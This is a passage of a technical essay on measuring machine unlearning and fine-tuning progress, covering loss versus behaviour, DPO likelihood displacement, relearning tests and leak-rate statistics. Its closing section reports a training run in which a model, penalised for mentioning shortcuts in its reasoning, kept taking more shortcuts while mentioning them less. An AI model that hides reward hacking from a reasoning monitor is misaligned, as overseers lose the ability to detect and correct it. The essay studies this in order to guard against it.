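The objection is weaker when testers also run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge. Lee and colleagues used the English-only model as this control, and the backdoor study used a clean network. Any recovery beyond the control's must come from what the unlearned model kept. Another safeguard is to choose facts that can't be guessed from one another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of these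 forgotten facts and tested them on the others. On the others, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

Retraining doesn't always recover that much. In one test from *Unlearning That Lasts*, retraining on two of five forgotten topics brought back very little of the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions about them correctly at first and 9 of 60 after five times as much retraining. This result is encouraging, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone, because a different test might still recover it.

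### When outputs are what matters

Someone who runs a chatbot and only needs it to stop giving certain answers may reasonably care about outputs alone. Old features behind zero weights can't affect users who can't see or change the weights. Yong and colleagues accept that output measures may then be sufficient in practice. The operator still needs to sample many answers to varied questions.

The hidden layers matter more when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then retrain the model, or when an auditor has to check that a company has deleted someone's data. They can also matter when an operator keeps the weights private but continues to train the model. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. A routine update could therefore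 accidentally bring back the unwanted answers.

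## Whether the same gap appears in ordinary fine-tuning and preference training

Unlike most training, which tries to lower a loss, unlearning tries to raise one. In ordinary training, developers often use the loss to decide when to stop. They set aside some examples, called the validation set, and compute the model's loss on them as training goes on. A rise in this validation loss is the standard sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. People who fine-tune language models have often kept training after this rise, against the textbook advice to stop, and ended up with better models.

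### Training past the lowest validation loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers. The validation loss started to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept improving. Scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers labelers will prefer, also kept improving. The researchers used these scores rather than the loss to choose the final version.

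Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Perplexity on held-out text rose while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers improved. They therefore picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts with no recorded answers. People later rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts.

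Many of these prompts were open-ended, so the recorded answer was one of many good ones. A model can learn to answer in a different way, give the recorded wording less probability, and still write a better answer.

Researchers have found the same pattern in agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), models learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a stronger model's demonstrations as training examples. In 10 of 11 runs, the validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the success rate always peaked at the third epoch or later. In one run, it rose from 45.4% after the first epoch to 52.1% after the sixth. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have given success rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below the peak, with a median of 3.9. Teacher forcing probably contributes to this. The loss measures how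 well the model predicts each step given the stronger model's earlier steps, but the trained agent has to continue from its own searches and their results.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar curves for Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs of a 50-epoch run, while success on both familiar and harder tasks could keep improving much later. But some late checkpoints were suddenly much worse, so training as long as possible isn't safe either. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), three variants of a training method had similar loss curves that all reached their minimum near step 600. One variant was most accurate at that point, but the other two were most accurate at the end of training, at step 1,396.

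### How much the gap costs

For short answers that are either right or wrong, relying on the loss can lower accuracy only slightly. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from 60 completed runs on mathematics problems. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.70 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, and choosing the checkpoint that most often agreed with the others beat it by 0.85 points. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, these two methods beat choosing by loss by slightly more than a point.

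However, neither alternative clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. On mathematics, their advantages were 0.01 and 0.15 points, both within the margin of error. A developer who always kept the last checkpoint would have done about as well as one who tested hundreds of generated answers.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss can also avoid damage to other abilities that the loss doesn't measure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models with about 8 billion parameters on four customer tasks at the AI infrastructure company Baseten. With 5,000 examples, the validation loss was lowest by about the second epoch, and by the eighth it had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks. An automatic judge's scores for the trained task held steady or rose, but one model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit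 instructions, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

Two fine-tuned models can have nearly equal loss and still behave quite differently. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run without lowering the learning rate over time, the validation loss was almost the same (0.13 instead of 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was lower too. This was a single run.

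The judge's scores should be read with some caution because O'Neill and colleagues built the training data by revising answers until they passed the same evaluation. The scores still give the best evidence that the loss is a useful signal. Across 220 results from runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, a lower validation loss generally went with a higher judged score for a given model, task and fine-tuning method, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. All these runs lasted one epoch, so none had reached the stage at which the loss and the task score diverge. Loss seems to work well for choosing a learning rate but less well for choosing how long to train.

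### How a few confident errors raise the average

The effect is easier to see in classifiers, because their answers can't be worded in many acceptable ways. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 test pictures into two categories. Early in training, it gets 70 right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.70 on each of those and 0.20 on each of the other 30. Later, it gets 75 right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of those but only 0.005 on each of its 25 errors.

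| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Loss on each correct answer (nats) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Loss on each error (nats) | 1.61 | 5.30 |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.73 | 1.36 |

The average loss nearly doubles even though the classifier makes fewer mistakes, because it is much more confident in the mistakes it still makes. The median loss falls from 0.36 to 0.05.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the same gap in a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. While the test loss was rising, the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured the loss separately on correctly and incorrectly classified test images, using a similar network on CIFAR-10. The average loss on the correctly classified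 images kept falling, so the rise in test loss came entirely from the misclassified ones. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by enlarging its weights, which makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones.

This kind of rise in loss is partly reversible. Guo and colleagues divide all the logits by one number, chosen on validation data, which is the same operation as the temperature setting in text generation. In the example above, dividing the late classifier's logits by 4 halves its average loss, from 1.36 to 0.68 nats, without changing any of its answers.

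Text classifiers behave similarly. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a small language model trained to decide which AI system should handle a request. Across 20 runs, its validation loss was lowest at the fourth or fifth epoch and then rose, while F1, a score based only on the model's final decisions, improved slightly and leveled off at about 0.91.

Overconfidence may help a language model that samples its answers. A more peaked distribution produces fewer unlikely tokens, and in a task with many steps, one bad token can ruin the attempt. The Wikipedia agents were tested at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p limit, where this would matter most. This is still a guess, because the experiment didn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of better choices.

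### When preference training makes both answers less likely

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss can get worse while behavior improves. In preference training, the loss can improve while the recorded good answer becomes less likely. This can happen in direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. Let a be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, and b the change in the rejected answer's. For one pair,

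DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−β(a − b))),

where β is a positive constant. The loss depends only on the difference a − b. With β = 0.1, the following outcomes illustrate the consequence:

| Preferred answer, a (nats) | Rejected answer, b (nats) | DPO loss | Preferred answer's probability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| +4 | −4 | 0.371 | 55 times as high |
| −2 | −10 | 0.371 | 14% as high |
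| −52 | −60 | 0.371 | about 3 in 10²³ |

In the third row, the preferred answer has lost 86% of its probability, yet the loss is as low as in the second row, where that answer has become much more likely. The last three rows look the same on the loss curve.

The DPO loss also depends only on how much the two log-probabilities change. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. If training lowers these by 2 and 10 nats, to −62 and −50, the model is still about 160,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. To reverse the order, a − b would have to exceed 20, which corresponds to a loss below 0.127. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't show that the model ranks the pair correctly.

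Researchers use the term likelihood displacement when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven papers that report or analyze it, including *Unintentional Unalignment* by Razin and colleagues. A hypothetical example shows how training a model to refuse could make it less safe. Suppose the model has three possible replies to a harmful request: a polite refusal with probability 0.5, a curt refusal with 0.3, and a harmful answer with 0.2. A developer trains it to prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. If the polite refusal falls to 0.4 and the curt one to 0.01, the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.55. But the probabilities must add up to one, so the harmful answer rises from 0.2 to 0.59.

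In real models, the lost probability can go to many other answers. The squeezing effect suggests that much of it goes to answers that were already likely, which may be better or worse than the preferred answer in the data.

### Why DPO permits displacement, and a loss designed to resist it

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the goal behind DPO, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model. If t is an answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, the penalty for moving away is

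penalty = sum over all answers of (starting probability × f(t)),

and DPO uses f(t) = t log t. They prove that a weaker goal, which adds up the penalty only over the answers in the training data, leads to exactly the same loss. DPO therefore can't distinguish between staying close everywhere and staying close only on the recorded answers.

Under the weaker goal, the shape of f matters. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so the penalty is smallest when a recorded answer, even the preferred one, has fallen to about 37% of its starting probability. Pipano and colleagues show that if some unrecorded answer has a reward at least as high as those of the recorded answers, every optimal solution leaves each recorded answer at or below that level. This condition is easy to meet, since a prompt usually has two recorded answers and an enormous number of possible ones.

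They call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at t = 1 or higher. Their example, f(t) = (log t)²/2, is lowest at exactly 1 and gives a new loss:

SquaredPO loss = log(1 + e^(−β(ae^(−a) − be^(−b)))).

The factor e^(−a) penalizes a drop in the preferred answer's log-probability more heavily the further it falls. SquaredPO's loss also flattens much sooner than DPO's. At β = 0.01, the value they used, DPO's loss falls to 0.007 only when the gap between a and b reaches 500 nats. SquaredPO's loss reaches the same value once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 4.7 nats, if the preferred answer's hasn't changed. After that, training pushes little on either answer.

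They tested both losses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Preferred summaries lost probability under both, but much less under SquaredPO. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those of the model before training:

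| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, DPO had made the summaries clearly worse. But after one epoch, DPO's win rate was still as good as SquaredPO's, even though preferred summaries had already become less likely. The two methods were also nearly equal on two general benchmarks. A model can therefore still give decent answers after the preferred ones have become somewhat less likely, so the probability of a recorded answer, used alone, is no better a measure of quality here than in unlearning. SquaredPO's win rates never rose much above 50%, so in this test it mainly kept the summaries from getting worse.

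The evidence comes mostly from one model and one dataset. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but did not prove that it is sufficient. A low SquaredPO loss also does not guarantee that the preferred answer has kept its probability. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer falls by 10, the loss is practically zero, because the term for the rejected answer is about 15,000 times as large as the term for the preferred answer.

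### Where a lower loss does predict better abilities

The loss is a better signal of performance in pretraining, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of varied text. O'Neill and colleagues review studies in which performance depends largely on the pretraining loss, regardless of the model's size, and in which the loss reliably predicts the average error over many tasks. Predictions for single tasks are much noisier. When the pretraining text differs too much from the task, a lower loss sometimes accompanies worse results.

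In their own measurements on nine pretrained models, models with a lower loss on the recorded answers to four tasks generally scored higher on those tasks than others in the same family, Qwen3 or Llama. Only three of the nine models were Llamas, so the pattern within that family is tentative. Across both families, the correlation was weak (−0.35), and on some tasks Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers.

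How closely a measure of change tracks benchmark scores also depends on the range of models compared. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied compressed versions of two language models, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each version's token probabilities had moved from the original's. Over all 28 versions of one model and 41 of the other, larger divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. Measures based on perplexity gave the same result.

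They explain this by counting the prompts on which compression turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse:

change in score = changed prompts × (2 × share that improved − 1) ÷ all prompts.

If the answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts change, the score falls by 2 percentage points when 40% of the changes are improvements and rises by 2 points when 60% are. The divergence tracked the number of changes fairly well but gave little indication of whether they were improvements. Heavy compression mostly makes answers worse, so a large divergence reliably indicates a worse model. Unlearning is harder to judge this way because it is supposed to change the model, and the amount of change doesn't show whether the intended answers changed.

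Loss is a much less ambiguous signal of behavior in pretraining, because the training text resembles what the model will later write and is so broad that adjusting a few phrases can't reduce the average loss much. Fine-tuning uses a narrower set of examples and often repeats them. Gradient ascent uses a small forget set and makes the model less likely to produce that text, without specifying what it should produce instead.

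After fine-tuning, the loss on broad text can still reveal side effects that task scores miss. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained two language models with six methods. The methods often reached similar task scores but raised the loss on Wikipedia text by different amounts. The paper counts that rise itself as forgetting, so the rise suggests which models to examine more closely but doesn't show how the models' answers changed.

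A low average loss is also more reliable evidence than a high one, for a mathematical reason. As shown earlier, any recorded token with a loss below 0.693 nats is the model's first choice. Because no token can have a loss below zero, an average of 0.14 nats, as in the overfitted eight-epoch run, means that at most about 20% of the tokens can have a loss of 0.693 or more. At least about 80% of the recorded tokens are therefore still the model's first choice given the recorded text before them. A high average gives no such guarantee, because a few tokens with extreme losses can account for almost all of it.

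## What to watch while a training intervention runs

Someone training a model to drop a behavior has to decide when to stop and whether the training worked. People disagree about whether to rely on the forget loss, comparison with a retrained model, repeated sampling or tests of the hidden layers, often because they have different situations in mind. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training is for, whether a retrained model exists for comparison, and whether outsiders can query the model repeatedly or retrain it themselves.

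### Matching the measure to the situation

| Aim | Circumstances | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hide that a record was in the training data | Retrained models exist | Difference from their loss on the record, plus membership inference attacks |
| Hide that a record was in the training data | No retrained model | Loss on similar unseen text, as a rough target only |
| Stop an unwanted kind of answer | Each user asks once or twice | Average rate of unwanted answers over many samples and prompts |
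| Stop an unwanted kind of answer | Users can ask repeatedly and recognize a hit | Leak@k, the worst of k sampled answers |
| Stop an unwanted kind of answer | Someone will train the model further | The same sampling, repeated after further training |
| Remove knowledge | A retrained model exists | Leakage and answer margins relative to that model, plus relearning tests on both |
| Remove knowledge | No retrained model | Relearning tests that retrain on some facts and ask about unrelated ones |

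The forget loss is the main measure only when the aim is to hide a record. Even then, the right value comes from a model retrained without that record, and a developer who had that model would deploy it. Retraining is more useful for tuning the unlearning method in advance. The developer can retrain without a few sample records, adjust the method until its results match the retrained model's, and use the same settings for later requests. This works only if the later requests resemble the samples, because the right loss differs between records.

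Which kind of further training to test depends on who will train the model next. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used twelve methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then trained each resulting model further, either on the forgotten text or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Among methods without special protection, those that push predictions away from the original model's, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), generally made the removal last better under training on the forgotten text. After training on unrelated tasks, the order could reverse, with RMU's removal lasting better than NPO's when measured with multiple-choice questions. A company that publishes its weights should test training on the forgotten text, because an attacker would choose it, while a company that plans only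 routine updates should test training on unrelated tasks.

Developers should also test the model in the form they will release, which is often compressed. Fan and colleagues used NPO to make a model unlearn a set of books, then compressed it. Its score on questions about those books stayed at 2.1 at 8 bits per weight but rose to 30.3 at 4 bits. Its score on retained material fell from 55.3 to 48.8, so compression brought back forgotten content while making the model slightly worse overall. On hazardous biology, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28% after compression.

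### What the forget loss is still good for

The forget loss is a good check that the updates are having an effect. If it stays flat for the first few dozen steps of gradient ascent, the learning rate may be too low, the sign may be wrong or the code may have frozen the weights. The forget loss also gives early warning of divergence, especially when the retain loss starts to rise too.

Recording the loss for each token makes it more useful and requires no extra computation. As shown earlier, a token with a loss below 0.693 nats is certainly still the model's first choice, and one with a loss above about 10.8 nats certainly isn't. The share of tokens in each group is easier to interpret than the average loss. Once the loss on every token that carries the content exceeds 10.8 nats, greedy decoding can't reproduce the content in that wording, so further gradient ascent on those tokens would achieve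 little and may damage the model.

The loss can also help compare runs that use the same forget set and formula. Sondej, Yang and colleagues used it this way in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), where they trained three small models to lose the ability to write Python. They chose the loss for its high signal-to-noise ratio, but added two safeguards. They rejected any run whose retain loss rose by more than 0.05, and they scored the rest by their forget loss after a fixed amount of retraining on the forget set. The second safeguard was important because almost every method they tried made the forget loss high during unlearning, but retraining typically brought it back down at once. They also recommend checking that the loss has risen on all the unwanted tokens, not only a few.

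When Sondej and colleagues moved on to hazardous biology, they judged the runs by accuracy on questions and allowed general knowledge scores to drop by at most one percentage point. They sampled the general knowledge answers instead of taking the most probable ones, because the most probable answer switches abruptly, which made it hard to predict which runs would break the limit.

A high forget loss can't justify releasing a model or ranking two different methods. It is also a poor guide to when to stop training, as a run in *Confess What You Know* shows. The model had memorized ten facts about each of 20 fictional authors from TOFU, and the run used gradient ascent to try to make it forget five of the ten. The table gives the average probability of the targeted answers and the overlap between the model's written answers and the recorded ones. "Omitted" facts are the other five about the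 same authors, and "retained" facts are about other authors.

| Step | Probability, targeted | Overlap, targeted | Overlap, omitted | Overlap, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.976 | 0.967 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.563 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.473 | 0.695 | 0.709 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.426 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.424 | 0.631 | 0.640 |

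Training from step 24 to step 60 did more harm than good, because overlap fell by 0.14 on the targeted facts and by 0.17 on the retained ones. The probability of the targeted answers fell by more than half over those steps, which a developer could have mistaken for steady progress. The gap between retained and targeted overlap was widest at step 24. A developer who compared written answers would have gone back to that checkpoint or, more likely, changed the method, because the model had already lost about a fifth of its overlap on retained facts by step 24. The model forgot the omitted facts only as fast as the retained ones, so the forgetting had not spread to other facts about the same people.

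### How the measures compare with one another

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the measures themselves in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They reasoned that a measure of stored knowledge should rank models similarly before and after someone tries to draw the knowledge out. They unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU from two models with four methods, which gave 24 combinations. They then applied four kinds of interference: prompts designed to get around refusals, predictions read from the middle layers, brief retraining, and random changes to 5% of the recorded tokens. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between scores before and after the interference.

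They compared perplexity, ROUGE-L, memorization accuracy, the divergence from the original model's predictions, and a less familiar measure called extraction strength:

extraction strength = 1 − (fewest recorded tokens the model needs as a start ÷ tokens in the answer).

The model has to complete the rest of the answer exactly, using greedy decoding. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75.

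Extraction strength was the most stable metric overall, and its advantage was clearest under retraining and in the middle-layer test. ROUGE-L did worst under retraining. In the middle-layer test, perplexity on retained data showed a negative correlation, so models that looked better before the test tended to look worse during it. These correlations are evidence that a metric is stable, but they can't show that it is accurate, because nobody knew how much knowledge each model really held. Retraining also changes that knowledge, so Wang and colleagues give more weight to the prompt and middle-layer tests.

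Extraction strength can be calculated from the answer margins. Greedy decoding completes the recorded answer if and only if every remaining margin is positive, so the model must be given every token up to and including the last one with a negative margin. Extraction strength is the fraction of the answer that remains after that token. If only the first of 20 tokens has a negative margin, the score is 0.95, which correctly indicates that the model retains nearly all of the answer. But the score is zero if only the last token has a negative margin, even though the model might write the first 19 unaided. A developer can calculate extraction strength from the same pass that gives the loss, but should also look at the individual margins.

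Wang and colleagues also dealt with the problem that one method may forget more while another retains more. They blended each unlearned model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights.

For Llama 2, the methods were compared on forgotten answers at the largest α that kept at least 90% of the original extraction strength on retained answers. Lower scores on the forgotten answers mean stronger forgetting. The drift penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on retained data.

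| Method | 1% task, recorded wording | 1% task, reworded | 5% task, recorded wording | 10% task, recorded wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
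| RMU | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before blending, plain gradient ascent scored near zero on both forgotten and retained answers. On the 5% task, restoring the retained answers also brought the forgotten ones back almost completely, to 0.70, so most of the apparent forgetting had been general damage. The best method also depends on the test. On the 1% task, gradient ascent with a retain loss did best on the recorded wording, while plain gradient ascent did best on reworded answers. Small differences between methods are weak evidence, because scores on retained answers still ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 after matching.

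In the same study, stopping earlier with the drift penalty on Llama 2's 5% task cut extraction strength on forgotten answers from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised it on retained answers from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 1% task, stopping earlier preserved more of both the forgotten and the retained answers. These results are evidence against any fixed rule for training longer, including the advice to continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss jumps.

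Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests with written answers. In one example, the original model correctly answers that a certain laboratory method risks recreating dangerous pathogens. After unlearning with NPO, the model picks a wrong option, which counts as success. When asked to write its answer, it repeats "@nate" over and over. The multiple-choice score was based only on the four option letters. NPO had made all four about equally unlikely, while meaningless tokens became the most likely. RMU kept the letters among the likely tokens and changed their order, though in this example the RMU model's written answer was also nonsense.

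NPO and RMU scored almost the same on the hazardous questions, 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, NPO scored 46% and RMU scored 60%. The gap was wider on tasks that require writing, where NPO did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. It also did much worse on these tasks than methods with multiple-choice scores similar to its own.

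Scoring written answers also has limits. Fan and colleagues count a response as a leak if it implies the correct answer, so gibberish gets a perfect score for forgetting, just as it does on the harmful rate. They also showed the model two example answers in the format "C. tiger" before each question, which makes their test less open-ended than a real conversation. Their results support testing written answers about the forgotten topic alongside written answers about other topics.

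*OpenUnlearning* (2025) aims to make such comparisons routine. It compares eight unlearning methods on ten measures within one framework, and it also tests the measures themselves. The project released all the models it evaluated, so other researchers can test a new measure on them instead of introducing it alongside a new method that it happens to favor.

### A routine for each checkpoint

These findings suggest a routine that a developer could follow:

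1. Before training, sample the original model's answers to every test prompt. The prompts should include the recorded questions, reworded versions, related questions that are not in the forget set, and unrelated tasks. Set aside some prompts of each kind until the end.
2. At each checkpoint, run the recorded answers through the model once. Record the loss, probability and margin at the tokens that carry the content, such as "English" in an answer about an author's language.
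3. Generate answers to the reworded and related prompts, using the decoding settings that users will have. Score them for leakage, and read some of them.
4. Test retained ability with tasks that require writing. Compare the length and variety of the replies with the original model's.
5. Save the weights, so that it is possible to go back.
6. Before release, sample many answers to the prompts set aside at the start.

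The first step also shows which items the model never knew. In a second run from *Confess What You Know*, the forget set included facts the model had never learned. After 60 steps, the average probability of retained answers fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 in the run without those facts, while the targeted facts were hardly more forgotten. The paper proposes asking the model what it knows about a person and keeping in the forget set only the claims it repeats consistently across samples. This misses any knowledge the questions don't bring out, but it avoids training against answers the model wouldn't give.

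Checkpoints have to be frequent enough to catch the turning point. Gradient ascent peaked after six updates on one TOFU task, so checking once per pass through a larger dataset could miss the useful model. Steps 2 and 4 take little enough compute to run every few updates on a small sample. It is enough to generate full sets of answers at the checkpoints where a margin changes sign or the retain loss shifts.

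Reading the results together helps the developer find the cause of a problem. If the margins at the key tokens have turned negative but the written answers still leak, the model is probably expressing the content in other words, and the forget set needs examples with more varied wording. If leakage falls along with performance on unrelated tasks, the model may be collapsing, and the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the loss, margins and leakage have all leveled off too high, the forgetting and retain losses may be balancing each other, and training longer with the same settings is unlikely to help.

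Text variety needs both an upper and a lower limit, because collapse lowered it in some of the runs by Yao and colleagues and raised it in another. Variety also falls when a model gives a fixed refusal, even if the model hasn't collapsed, so a change in either direction is a reason to read the replies.

It is reasonable to stop training once leakage on the reworded and related prompts has reached its target, provided retained ability has not fallen below a limit chosen in advance. The target depends on the aim. For knowledge removal, it could be the leakage of a model that never saw the data. For memorized text, it can be the model's scores on unseen passages, as in the stopping rule of Jang and colleagues. For harmful answers, the developer has to decide what rate is acceptable and collect enough samples to detect it.

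### How many clean samples are enough

When none of n independent samples leaks, the upper bound that Scholten and colleagues use has a simple approximation. At 95% confidence, the bound is the leak rate p at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n samples leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/n, so a hundred clean samples still allow a rate of 3%. At that rate, a model asked a million questions of this kind would leak about 30,000 times. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean samples, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n samples leaks, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two leak, it rises to about 6.3/n.

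These bounds cover only the kinds of prompts that the developer samples. If a developer samples 100 answers to each of ten prompts and finds no leaks, all 1,000 answers are clean, but they test only ten prompts. That result is consistent with as many as 26% of all prompts being leaky. If some wordings might leak while others don't, sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts is more informative. Even then, the bound applies to the average leak rate over prompts, and a 0.3% average could mean that three prompts in a thousand leak every time.

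The bound is also weaker if the judge misses some leaks. If it detects only 80% of leaks, 100 clean results are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 3.7%, instead of 3%.

A developer who tests at every checkpoint and stops at the first clean result will often stop because of luck. Suppose the true leak rate stays at 3% throughout a run and the developer draws 100 samples at each of 20 checkpoints. Each checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of showing no leaks, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 62%. The final test therefore needs fresh samples, preferably on the prompts set aside at the start.

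During training, small samples are enough to detect large changes but not small ones. With 100 answers per checkpoint, a leak rate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, so a drop from ten leaks to five could easily be chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of this noise, because the difficulty of the prompts stays the same.

### When training acts on the measure

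Even a good measure of behavior can fail once training acts on it. An accident at Google is an example from outside unlearning. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

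Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

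If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the model would have taken 46 silently, up from 11, and mentioned 80, down only from 89. The 61% drop was in how often certain words appeared, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the model was improving greatly when its behavior was getting worse.

A penalty on what the model writes about shortcuts can fall because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it writes about them less, and nothing in the penalty favors the first. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the decline in mentions came from penalizing the reasoning directly. The evidence is one small run and one comparison, but it fits Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its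 reasoning.

The same thing could happen to the leakage scores used in unlearning. If training penalizes answers that a keyword filter flags, the model might learn to write "the language of Shakespeare" instead of "English". Choosing the best of 50 runs by their leakage scores causes a milder version of this problem, because some runs will rank higher due to the filter's mistakes. Developers can guard against both by keeping at least one measure out of training and checkpoint selection, such as a separate set of prompts scored by people. In Google's run, the solutions themselves served as this separate measure, and examining them revealed an increase in shortcuts that was becoming harder to see in the written reasoning.
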